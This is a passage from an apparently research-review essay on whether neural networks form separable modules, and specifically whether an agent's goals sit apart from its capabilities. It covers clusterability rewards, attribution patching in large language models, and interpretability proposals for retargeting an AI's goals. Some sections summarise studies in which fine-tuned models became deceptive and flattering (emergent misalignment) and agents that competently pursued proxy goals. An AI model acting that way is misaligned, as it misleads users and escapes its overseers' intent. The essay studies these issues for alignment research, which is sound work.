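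They then added a term to the training loss that rewarded a high C, usually with four groups of neighbouring neurons fixed in advance. These arbitrary groups worked as well as groups found by clustering. A one-layer transformer solved an addition task with all its weight matrices completely divided. A network can therefore form structural modules from groups of neurons that the researcher chooses before training.

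The set of parts needed to recognize a CIFAR-10 class had on average 61.25% more parameters in an ordinary network than in the modular one. The reward acts on only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so the loss of those weights cannot explain the difference. Some groups of neurons in the modular network specialized in particular classes, but this was equally true in the ordinary network. When Golechha and colleagues trained the language model Gemma on chemistry questions, the groups did not specialize by category with or without the reward, and the modular version performed worse.

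*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) rewards modules for handling different images rather than for having separate weights. It splits a layer of 512 neurons into four modules, and for each image only the module with the strongest activation stays on. One loss term makes the choice of module decisive for each image, and another spreads the images evenly across modules, since otherwise the same module could be selected for every image. Neither term uses the class labels.

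Their measure is the mutual information between an image's class and its most active module. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and at most ln 4 (about 1.39) for four modules. On 100 classes from ImageNet, it was 0.649 with competition (57.8% accuracy), 0.049 with the clusterability reward of Golechha and colleagues (57.7%), and 0.036 with ordinary training (58.8%).

The difference looks smaller in the ablations. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that responded to it most often, then disabled each module in turn. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accuracy fell on a module's own classes than on other classes.

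| Training | Second fully connected layer | Third fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 10.99 | 18.15 |
| Clusterability reward | 21.90 | 13.89 |
| Ordinary | 10.58 | 6.77 |

In the second layer, competition did no better than ordinary training, and the clusterability reward had the largest gap. Competition did divide the classes evenly among modules, while the clusterability reward left most of them in one or two. The clearest benefit was in the third layer. Competition in the first fully connected layer reduced accuracy, which suggests that early features serve many classes, much as early weights served several rules in Shi and colleagues' work.

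Directly training a network to form modules doesn't always work. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks whose training penalized shared information between groups of neurons. Only half of the trials produced robust modules. In the successful trials, the groups' activity separated within about 300 training steps, while their weights separated more gradually.

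### Many tasks and limited connections

Training on more tasks can also increase modularity in small networks. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, trained recurrent networks on up to 20 cognitive tasks and calculated Q from the absolute values of the recurrent weights. In networks of 64 or 32 neurons, Q had no clear relation to the number of tasks. In networks of 25 or 16 neurons, which had difficulty learning all the tasks, Q rose with the number of tasks.

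They also trained networks of 84 neurons that started with no connections, adding 10 every 500 batches of training data until there were 800. These networks became more modular than networks that had 800 connections from the start. This held whether they placed connections at random, according to distances between areas of the human cortex, or by a mixture of the two.

In the larger study that followed, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (2026), Wu, Deng and colleagues compared three ways of training. Networks that learned several tasks at once were more modular than networks that learned one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Networks that learned the tasks one after another were the most modular, and they kept performing well when the researchers removed some of their connections. Shi and colleagues add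 that reusing the learned pattern of connections with fresh weights can improve later learning, particularly in small networks.

Another constraint comes from Dale's principle in biology, which holds that a neuron's outgoing connections are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. Wang and colleagues built this into recurrent networks in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, but let each neuron switch between excitatory and inhibitory during training. On 20 cognitive tasks, the networks were as accurate as ordinary ones but sparser and more modular.

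In a task that required choosing the stronger of two noisy signals, the constrained network's neurons formed two groups, one for each choice, with mostly excitatory weights within groups and mostly inhibitory weights between them. An ordinary network did not show this pattern. The constrained networks also forgot less when they learned four tasks in sequence, and they earned more reward in two reinforcement-learning environments, landing a spacecraft and running.

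The sign rule may not be the only cause of the modules, because the way Wang and colleagues implement it also makes the network sparse from the start. They set all negative entries of a weight matrix to zero before applying each neuron's sign, so about half of the recurrent weights are initially zero.

### Modules under ordinary training

Ordinary training includes few of the pressures that produce modules. It often uses an L2 penalty, which did little for modularity in experiments by Shi and colleagues. The L2 penalty is also equivalent to the additive noise that failed to produce modules in experiments by Qian and colleagues. Strong modules mostly appear when something discourages connections or when the task has clearly separable parts, so a module in a penalized network may reflect the penalty more than the task.

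Shi and colleagues' comparison shows that the penalty raised M, but not whether it would produce specialized weights on a task without separate parts, because all of their tasks had separate rules with separate outputs. Checking this requires applying the same penalty to an undivided task. Filan and colleagues came closest when they trained networks on random labels, and those networks were about as clusterable as networks that had learned to read digits.

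Some evidence points the other way. Driscoll and colleagues found shared functional modules in recurrent networks trained without noise and with more neurons than they needed, and the image networks of Dobs and colleagues processed faces and objects separately without being designed to. Of the eleven tasks that Saha and colleagues' networks learned, two unrelated ones used largely separate sets of neurons in the softplus networks and partly separate directions in the tanh networks.

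Saha and colleagues point out that rotating a network's activation space can spread two independent computations over every neuron without making them less independent. An L2 penalty does not discourage this mixing, as the example with u and v showed. A sparsity penalty may therefore work partly by aligning an existing separation with individual neurons and weights, where clustering and ablation can find it. The subnetworks that could be recombined after training without any penalty fit this explanation. If the explanation is right, an ordinary network with a poor n-cut may still have functional modules.

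*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models develop specialized parts, even though they are not under the energy constraints that may favour specialization in brains.

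## Specialization in large language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Pengrui Han, Jacob Andreas, Evelina Fedorenko and Andrea Gregor de Varda, tests six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters for functional modules.

Brain imaging links four kinds of task to largely distinct networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people. Han and colleagues gave large language models 46 tasks from these four domains and compared the neurons that mattered most for each task.

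### Attribution patching

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the correct next word. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". To measure how much one neuron matters, researchers can run the model on the first prompt, replace that neuron's activation with its activation from the second, and record how far the model's prediction shifts from "are" towards "is". The smallest of the six models has 1.3 million neurons in its MLP blocks, so testing them all this way would take 1.3 million runs per pair.

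Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Researchers run the model on both prompts and record every neuron's activation, z. They then take the difference between the model's scores for "are" and "is" and compute its gradient, which is how much this difference changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for all neurons. Each neuron's estimated effect is

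attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × gradient.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and raising the activation by 1 increases the lead of "are" over "is" by 0.5. The neuron's attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A neuron with the same activations but no influence on the answer has an attribution of 0.

Han and colleagues add up each neuron's attributions over all the pairs in a task and keep the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. The method assumes that a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activation, which is only approximately true, so they check the results by ablation.

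### Four groups of tasks

The overlap between two tasks, measured as the intersection over union of their top neurons, averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share only a little under a quarter of their top neurons.

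Han and colleagues then grouped the tasks by these overlaps, without using the domain labels. They set the number of clusters to four in advance to match the four domains, and the ARI between the clusters and the domains was 0.78. Many of the tasks have never been tested in brain scanners, so their assignment to a domain is partly a hypothesis.

In the ablations, they replaced the activations of the top neurons for one task with those from the alternative prompt and measured accuracy on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The table gives the results for each domain's neurons.

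| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within domain (points) | Accuracy loss in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs of tasks within a domain. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average of 19.1. The separation is clearest for language, because ablating the other domains' neurons also lowered performance on the language tasks by only 0.4 points. This is a double dissociation between language and reasoning. The separation is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two kinds of loss was not statistically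 significant.

The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. In Qwen2.5-32B, mean ablation reduced the loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0 and the loss within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The losses in other domains remained smaller than those within the domain, at 0.6 points in both cases.

Selecting more neurons weakens the pattern. The overlap within domains was 4.3 times the overlap between domains for the top 0.1% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. The most specialized neurons are therefore a small minority, which fits Li and Subramani's results for sets of individual neurons.

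The neurons for the four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, although language neurons also appear in early ones. Han and colleagues did not test whether the neurons for each domain are strongly connected to each other, so these are functional modules and may not be structural ones.

### What the tasks and the method contribute

Tasks in the same domain often have similar wording, which could lead them to use the same neurons. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt format with two worked examples. To check whether wording explained the overlap, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by prompt similarity. The clusters from the best of four similarity measures matched the domains with an ARI of 0.39, half the value for neuron overlap. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than prompt similarity predicted, though the excess was smallest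 for the measure that best captures the meaning of whole sentences.

They also applied the whole procedure to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). A model passes a pair of prompts only if it favours the right continuation for both, so guessing would pass 25% of pairs. GPT-2 passed 77% of the language pairs but only 3 to 9% in the other domains, because it tended to favour the same continuation for both prompts. Its overlap within domains was 2.67 times its overlap between them, or 1.57 times without the language tasks. They conclude that modules appear only when a model can solve the tasks, so the modules cannot be a product of the datasets or the method.

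The GPT-2 results do not settle this for language. GPT-2's ratio of 2.67 is not far below the 3.5 of the two least modular large models, though a measure that accounts for the spread of the overlaps shows a wider gap. GPT-2 can also do the language tasks, so its results cannot show how much of the tasks' overlap would be present without learning.

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, measured overlap before training. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters from scratch and applied attribution patching at each step, using 14 of the same kinds of task. They defined overlap as the share of neurons common to two tasks' top sets, each containing 1% of the model's neurons, so the values are not directly comparable with those of Han and colleagues.

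Two nearly identical tasks require a noun to agree with a word such as "this" or "these", one with regular plurals and the other with irregular ones. Their overlap was already 0.153 in a network with random weights, which could not do either task. That is about 3.6 times Li and Li's baseline of 0.042, the average overlap between each of these tasks and a third that puts an adjective before the noun. Li and Li do not claim to know why the overlap exceeds the baseline. Part of the reason is probably that, in both tasks, the prompts differ from one another in the same words, so the same neurons' activations change.

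The overlap then rose in two sudden jumps, around steps 19 and 80, to between 0.53 and 0.61. A second training run had similar jumps at slightly different steps. So training increased the overlap between these tasks about fourfold, starting from a pattern that already existed.

The results on the physical tasks support those of the GPT-2 control. The small model never learned these tasks, and their overlap with each other stayed about equal to their overlap with tasks in other domains, except for a brief rise around step 20. Sharing a domain was therefore not enough to produce a module. Li and Li conclude that overlap rises above the baseline only in domains the model is learning. Their evidence comes from two runs of one small model, and they did no ablations.

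Together, these controls make it unlikely that the tasks and the method explain the separation between all four domains. The tasks and the method may explain part of the overlap between very similar tasks, several of which are in the language domain. The most direct check would be to apply attribution patching to untrained copies of the six large models.

The two papers also disagree about why modules form. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons prevent interference, in which training on one skill disturbs another. Li and Li argue that interference cannot be the origin of the pattern, since part of it exists before learning. Interference could still explain why the overlap grows during training.

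### Dispositions and abilities

All these modules separate one capability from another. None of the 46 tasks measures what the model tends to pursue. One social task tests whether the model can infer what a person who goes to the gym every day wants, but inferring someone else's goal is itself a capability.

The language-model research closest to the question about goals studies dispositions, which are stable tendencies in how a model uses its abilities, such as caution, deceptiveness or a particular character. A disposition is not quite a goal, because it need not aim at any outcome. But if researchers can change a disposition without changing the model's abilities, they have half of the double dissociation that would show a boundary between goals and capabilities.

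Many experiments change dispositions with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 32, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The change is simple, but it can alter every weight in the matrix, so it is not local.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, used LoRA to train two versions of each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one to prefer answers typical of the "thinking" type in the Myers-Briggs personality typology and the other to prefer answers typical of the "feeling" type. They tested both versions on school mathematics, elementary science and reading comprehension. Of the 24 scores, 22 changed by less than 1.2 percentage points, and the largest change was a fall of 2.25 points.

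The feeling and thinking versions made very different choices. For example, when recommending films, the feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B asked for more information in 74.8% of its responses, compared with 5.9% for the thinking version. The trained tendencies also partly persisted when the models were instructed to behave like the opposite type.

A change in disposition can also affect a model's apparent ability. One task was to interpret indirect answers to questions. The thinking version of Llama 3.2 3B called 2.7% of the answers unclear, while the feeling version called 72.4% unclear. Committing to an interpretation usually worked better, and the thinking version outscored the original model in all four cases.

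Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They used LoRA to train each of eight models separately on 13 such datasets, making 104 versions, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. They also tested science knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, to separate misalignment from lost ability.

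Domingues and colleagues express the change in each behaviour as a fraction of the largest increase possible. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average change was 0.31, while its average ability score fell by only 1.7 points. Ability changed by at most 1.7 points in six of the eight models. The other two lost 5.9 and 6.7 points, and one of them, Ministral-3-14B, had the largest change in behaviour, at 0.57. The researchers caution that some of its apparent misalignment may be due to lost ability.

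Ability tests can also miss damage. After training, Qwen3-8B's score on the three ability tests rose by one point, but its share of coherent replies fell by 26.5 points. Training therefore changed more than the model's disposition.

### Directions and neurons

Other researchers change the activations instead of the weights. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 characters, such as a ghost, a lawyer or a jester, and averaged the activations for each character. They then subtracted the mean of these averages from the model's average activations in its normal role as an assistant, which gave a direction in activation space they called the Assistant Axis. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim to be someone else, sometimes with an invented human life story.

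To keep two of the models in their normal role, they set a minimum value τ for the activations' component along the axis. If h is the list of activations and v is the axis, scaled to length 1, they replace h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along v. If τ is 5 and the component is 3, the formula adds 2v and brings it up to 5. If the component is already 6, nothing changes.

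Lu and colleagues applied this intervention to 8 of 64 layers in one model and 16 of 80 in the other. It cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that ask the model to adopt a harmful character. Performance on instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional understanding did not fall overall. However, they chose the layers and the value of τ partly because these preserved performance on the same tests. Technical and practical questions also tend to keep the model in its assistant role, so the intervention may have little effect on most ability tests.

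Editing individual neurons has been less successful. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined an existing method that changes about 20,000 neurons to strengthen or weaken a personality trait in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model originally solved 75.4% of a set of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell by 16.0 percentage points on average when the method strengthened a trait and by 40.8 when it weakened one. They conclude that many of these neurons serve both personality and general knowledge.

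Their own method edits about 700 neurons, the ones whose activations differ most between text that shows a trait and text that shows its opposite. This reduced the average losses in mathematics to 10.3 and 5.1 points but gave slightly weaker control over personality, and losses on trivia questions were slightly larger than with the older method. So either the smaller set still contains neurons that serve both purposes, or the edits disturb later layers that serve both purposes.

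*Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) reports much smaller losses in performance. Editing neurons to promote ten basic human values in three models changed their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by at most 1.6 points. But the measured loss depends on the test. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the older method hardly changed scores on questions that require combining several facts, even though it severely reduced performance in mathematics.

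In all these experiments, researchers changed a disposition and checked for lost ability. None of them damaged an ability to see whether the disposition remained.

### One disposition or many

Even if dispositions are partly separate from abilities, they need not all be in the same place. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, used weight masks to look for them. For each personality, they multiplied the size of each weight by the average activation feeding into it on text typical of that personality, then removed the weights with the lowest scores. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the masks for opposite personality types, such as introvert and extrovert, kept almost the same weights, differing on average by 0.75 to 1.34%. Some types could not be separated at all.

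Directions for misalignment also vary. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted one from each of several models after harmful training and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In versions of Olmo, the directions from training on bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

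The training also affected some prompts much more than others. In 12 combinations of models and datasets, Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the harmful training data. The trained model's replies tended to be more harmful for closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This looks more like a change in how the model responds to certain kinds of input than a single change in its overall character. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, its misbehaviour increased, whereas removing the model's own direction reduced it.

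## Tests for a boundary between goal and capability

The argument for expecting an agent's network to have a separate goal part has four steps:

1. Agents can stay competent in new situations while pursuing the wrong thing.
2. So goal and competence can vary separately in an agent's behaviour.
3. So they depend on separate parts of the network.
4. So a good measure of modularity should find those parts.

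Experiments support the claim about competence well, but an agent's behaviour does not establish that its goal and capability are separate parts. Even if they are, the usual measures of modularity may not detect the separation.

### A formal definition of competent failure

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of what a policy does. They take the comparison from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who call a system a device if they describe it by a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent if they describe it by what it optimizes. For a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in one run, the two probabilities are

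p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

The sum for agents runs over the reward functions R that an agent might be pursuing, and the sum for devices runs over fixed policies d. The weight η is the prior probability of each R or d. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over its trajectories.

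Suppose a maze has 100 squares with only one route between any two, and a policy follows a ten-step route to one of them. If the policy is an agent that walks straight to its goal, and every square is equally likely to be that goal, the probability of this route is at least 1/100. If the policy is a device that is equally likely to make any of four moves at each square, the probability is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The route is therefore at least 10,000 times as probable under the agent explanation.

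Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on four kinds of trajectory in a small gridworld where any accessible square could be the goal. The table gives −log p for each explanation, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Behaviour | Agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training maze | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
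| Knows one route and acts randomly elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the Procgen games Langosco and colleagues proposed a plausible goal and showed that it fitted the behaviour. In one game, Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

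An agent that earns little reward might simply have lost its skills. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for this in their own version of the game by counting the keys that agents carried. In the levels that separate collecting keys from opening chests, agents could reach at most three chests, so an agent with more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake. They conclude that their agents kept enough skill to pursue the proxy goal of collecting keys.

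The definition depends only on behaviour, so a table listing the right move towards the corner for every square would count as an agent, just like a network that represents the corner and plans a route to it.

### The actor and critic learned different proxies

Langosco and colleagues also found that a single CoinRun agent can contain two different proxies. They compared the critic's estimates of future reward on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

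They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. If the actor had learned the same proxy as the critic, the agent should have stopped at the wall or returned to it. But all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent went through. So the critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

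Anyone looking for "the goal" in such a network could easily find the wrong one. Only the actor picks actions, so editing the critic's preference for the wall after training would not change what the agent does. The actor's proxy is also hard to distinguish from a habit. An agent trying to reach a place would stop there, but this one kept going in the same direction.

### From behaviour to parts

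Behaviour alone does not determine how to divide a policy into a goal and a level of competence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a policy as the output of a planner, a function that maps any reward function to a policy. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

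Three descriptions fit a maze agent that always walks to the corner. It may have the goal of reaching the corner and choose its moves well, have the goal of avoiding the corner and choose its moves as badly as possible, or have no goal and follow a fixed list of moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that choosing the simplest description does not solve the problem. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, descriptions like the fixed list are among the simplest, and reversing both the goal and the planner gives a description about as simple as the sensible one. Researchers therefore need an assumption about how agents plan. Langosco and colleagues assume that an agent tends to take trajectories that score well on its goal, which is reasonable for an agent that solves mazes. Under that assumption, goal and competence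 vary separately in behaviour.

This still does not show that goal and capability are separate parts of the network, because a CoinRun policy could be a set of rules that each have rightward motion built in. To make a policy with 50 such rules run left, a researcher would have to edit all 50. If the rules were instead "jump forward" and "run forward", and one part of the network determined which way was forward, a single edit to that part would be enough. The two policies would behave identically until someone edited them.

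A compact description of an agent's preferences does not show that its network separates goal from capability. Brown and Young could predict which objects their maze agents would come to prefer by tracking a few variables through training. These variables summarize the agents' choices, but the network may compute those choices in many places.

Training conditions probably affect whether a policy stores its goal separately from its skills. When the coin is always on the right, the network gains nothing by storing the direction separately, but if the target varies, one route-finding part can serve every target. Similarly, Kashtan and Alon's simulated evolution produced modular networks when the goals changed but shared subgoals. The case for separate parts is therefore weaker for the agents that inspired the question than for agents trained on many targets.

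Choosing a goal can also require capabilities. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. It accepts the split between goals and capabilities as a sensible description of behaviour, but points out that judging whether a target is reachable requires knowing what the agent can do. The part of such an agent that rejects bad targets therefore belongs to both sides of the boundary.

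Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goals need not have any consistent form inside a network. Different systems, or even different algorithms within one system, can pursue cheese in different ways. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained separate classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but these classifiers did no better than chance.

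The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Multiplying a linear network's weight matrices gives the function it computes, so unless one function solved both tasks, the weights must have contained enough information to identify the task. The classifiers applied to the weights failed to extract that information, perhaps because networks that compute the same function can store it with their neurons in a different order. The networks studied were themselves classifiers and did not act in any environment, so "goal" meant only the task they were trained on. Still, the result suggests that a goal part found in one agent may not look like the goal part of another.

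### A search with a replaceable target

The strongest version of the idea that goals are separable is a proposal by John Wentworth in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Wentworth assumes that a capable AI system will develop a general-purpose search process that looks for ways to achieve whatever target it is given, and that the system will have an internal concept of something people would want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. Researchers would then locate both and rewire the search to aim at the concept. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search.

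If it worked, developers could set the goal directly instead of relying on training to instil the right one. They would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth thinks they would probably have to repeat the procedure during training, while the search was only partly formed. Wentworth also acknowledges that either assumption could fail.

Critics in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted that a trained system's search would be general. Search is slow, so a system that can consider only a limited number of plans needs shortcuts that suggest good ones, and the best shortcuts may work for only one goal. One commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which relies on specialized estimates of which positions lead to a win. Changing its goal to having as many pawns as possible would make those estimates and its tables of solved endgames useless.

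Wentworth replied that some shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. For example, the route-finding algorithm A* first tries the squares with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance remaining. A simple estimate is the straight-line distance, which ignores walls. From a square at (1, 1) to a target at (4, 5), this distance is 5. If the target moves to (1, 3), the same formula gives 2, with only the target's coordinates changed.

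A table of true distances to the corner, accounting for walls, would lead a mouse there with fewer wrong turns, but it would be useless for reaching any other destination. Always placing the reward in the corner encourages an agent to learn this table, and the goal then becomes part of the skill.

Wentworth also points out that people can work towards almost any objective a job gives them, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. A general search would call itself to solve smaller problems, so researchers would retarget only the outermost call and let the search generate subgoals for the inner ones. The commenter who had pressed the point about shortcuts agreed that a system could plausibly have this structure, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks.

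### Many motivations and no central goal

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner instead propose shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes their view that human values are context-activated influences on decisions, called shards. For example, when a friend's smile activates a person's reward system, this strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time, the person tends to seek the friend's company in similar situations.

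Turner has applied the same idea to AI systems. On this view, a maze agent might have one motivation that draws it towards cheese when cheese is near and another that draws it towards the top-right corner, with no single place that stores the goal. This would explain why the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied reached the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, but so would a central search that receives different targets in different mazes.

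A shard pulls an agent towards an outcome and can draw on skills that other shards also use, whereas a habit is a fixed response, such as jumping at a gap. So shard theory is compatible with a boundary between goals and capabilities, but the goal side would have several small parts. Researchers could strengthen or weaken a motivation the agent already had, but could not give it an arbitrary new goal by changing one setting.

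### What would count as evidence

Three experiments could distinguish these accounts. The table gives the result that each account leads us to expect.

| Experiment | General search | Context-triggered motivations | Bundle of habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a target that the agent never pursued in training | The agent reaches it after one small edit | Works only if an existing motivation can serve | Fails without retraining |
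| Damage a shared skill | The agent still tries for its target but gets stuck | The same, for every motivation that uses the skill | Skill and direction disappear together |
| Copy a goal part into another agent | The recipient pursues the new target with its own skills | The recipient gains a tendency that appears in some contexts | The recipient gains particular moves |

The new target must not have been part of training. If the agent had already learned to reach it, the edit might only switch the agent from one learned behavior to another. The agent must also remain skilled after the edit, for example by taking routes as short as before. An edit that makes an agent drift left until it bumps into a target there would not be good evidence of a goal.

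It is harder to test whether damaging a skill has left the goal unchanged, because it is hard to tell what an agent is pursuing when it can't act well. One solution is to test the damaged agent where it doesn't need the skill. An agent that has lost route-finding but still pursues cheese should walk to the cheese in an open room.

Another test is to allow for the lost skill when judging whether the goal is intact. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures an agent's capabilities in controlled settings, then compares its behaviour on the whole task with the best it could do given those capabilities. Suppose a damaged agent manages each of two independent steps half the time. At best it will complete both about 25% of the time. If it completes 24%, it is still pursuing the target almost as well as it can, whereas 5% would suggest that the damage also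 affected the goal. The experiments on language models' dispositions left out this half of the double dissociation, in which capability is damaged but the goal is spared.

To transplant a goal, researchers can train a copy of an agent on a new reward and move the weights that changed most into the original, as *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* does with a small game-playing agent. Even if the original then pursues the new target, the moved weights may contain more than a goal, since training an agent to hunt cows may also make it better at hunting them. A stricter test would give the original a skill that the copy lacks, such as crossing water. If the moved weights carry a goal, the original should cross water to reach the new target.

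The agents also need to come from the same original network. Two agents trained separately may store the same goal in different neurons, so moving weights between them could fail even if both have a clear boundary.

### Changing a goal or changing a belief

Suppose a maze contains cheese at (2, 7) and a gem at (6, 3), and a cheese-seeking agent walks to (6, 3) after an edit. The edit may have changed the agent's belief about where the cheese is, not its goal.

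Moving the objects can help show which of the two changed. If the gem is at (1, 1) in the next maze and the same edit sends the agent there, the agent is following the gem. If the agent goes to (6, 3) again, the edit probably specified a place. A probe that reads the cheese's position from the network's activations provides a second check, since it should still give the true position after a change of goal.

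Neither check can rule out that the edit made the network mistake gems for cheese. In a simple maze, cheese only ends the run with a reward, so an agent that wants gems and an agent that mistakes gems for cheese would behave the same way. Their behavior would differ only if cheese had other effects, such as opening a door that the agent sometimes needs to use. Rajcic and Søgaard's example of a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow is similar, because part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside the mouse.

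Some researchers regard a change in where an agent believes the cheese is as a change in its motivation, since motivations must ultimately consist of such mechanical steps. This is a reasonable use of the word when the question is how the agent works. But the difference between changing a belief and changing a motivation matters for control, because an agent with a false belief may discover the error or make plans based on it that nobody foresaw.

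### A measure that finds a different boundary

A network can have separate goal and movement neurons and still divide most cleanly in some other way. For example, a small policy might have four neurons that read the goal and four that move the agent. Two of the goal neurons read the target's column (the x-axis) and two read its row (the y-axis). Two of the movement neurons move the agent left and right, and two move it up and down. Each goal neuron connects to all four movement neurons, with a weight of 3 to the two for its own axis and 1 to the others.

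Grouping by axis puts the column readers with the left-right neurons and the row readers with the up-down neurons. Each group has a volume of 32, and edges with a total weight of 8 leave it, so the n-cut is 8/32 + 8/32 = 0.5. Separating the four goal neurons from the four movement neurons puts every edge between the groups, so the n-cut is 2, the worst possible. A goal has to influence movement, so in a network this shallow the strongest connections cross the boundary. A goal part with several layers that sent only a pair of coordinates to the rest of the network would have a much lower n-cut.

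The adjusted Rand index (ARI) expresses how far the axis grouping is from the goal/capability boundary. Each axis group contains two goal neurons and two movement neurons, so the overlaps are 2, 2, 2 and 2, and four pairs of neurons are together in both groupings. Each grouping puts 12 of the 28 pairs together, and chance predicts 12 × 12/28 = 36/7 shared pairs. The score is

ARI = (4 − 36/7) / (12 − 36/7) = −1/6.

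Suppose a noisier measurement put three goal neurons and one movement neuron in one group, and three movement neurons and one goal neuron in the other. Six pairs would then be together in both groupings, giving an ARI of 1/8, compared with 12 pairs and an ARI of 1 for a perfect match.

A score of 1/8 is no evidence of a boundary in a network this small. Eight neurons can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Of these, 18 score −1/6, 16 score 1/8 and one scores 1, so a random grouping scores at least 1/8 nearly half the time.

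The x-axis and y-axis groups are real modules. Disabling the x-axis group would leave the agent unable to reach targets to its left or right, and disabling the y-axis group would do the same for targets above and below. This is a double dissociation between two capabilities, and each group contains half of the goal neurons.

### Why a goal part is easy to miss

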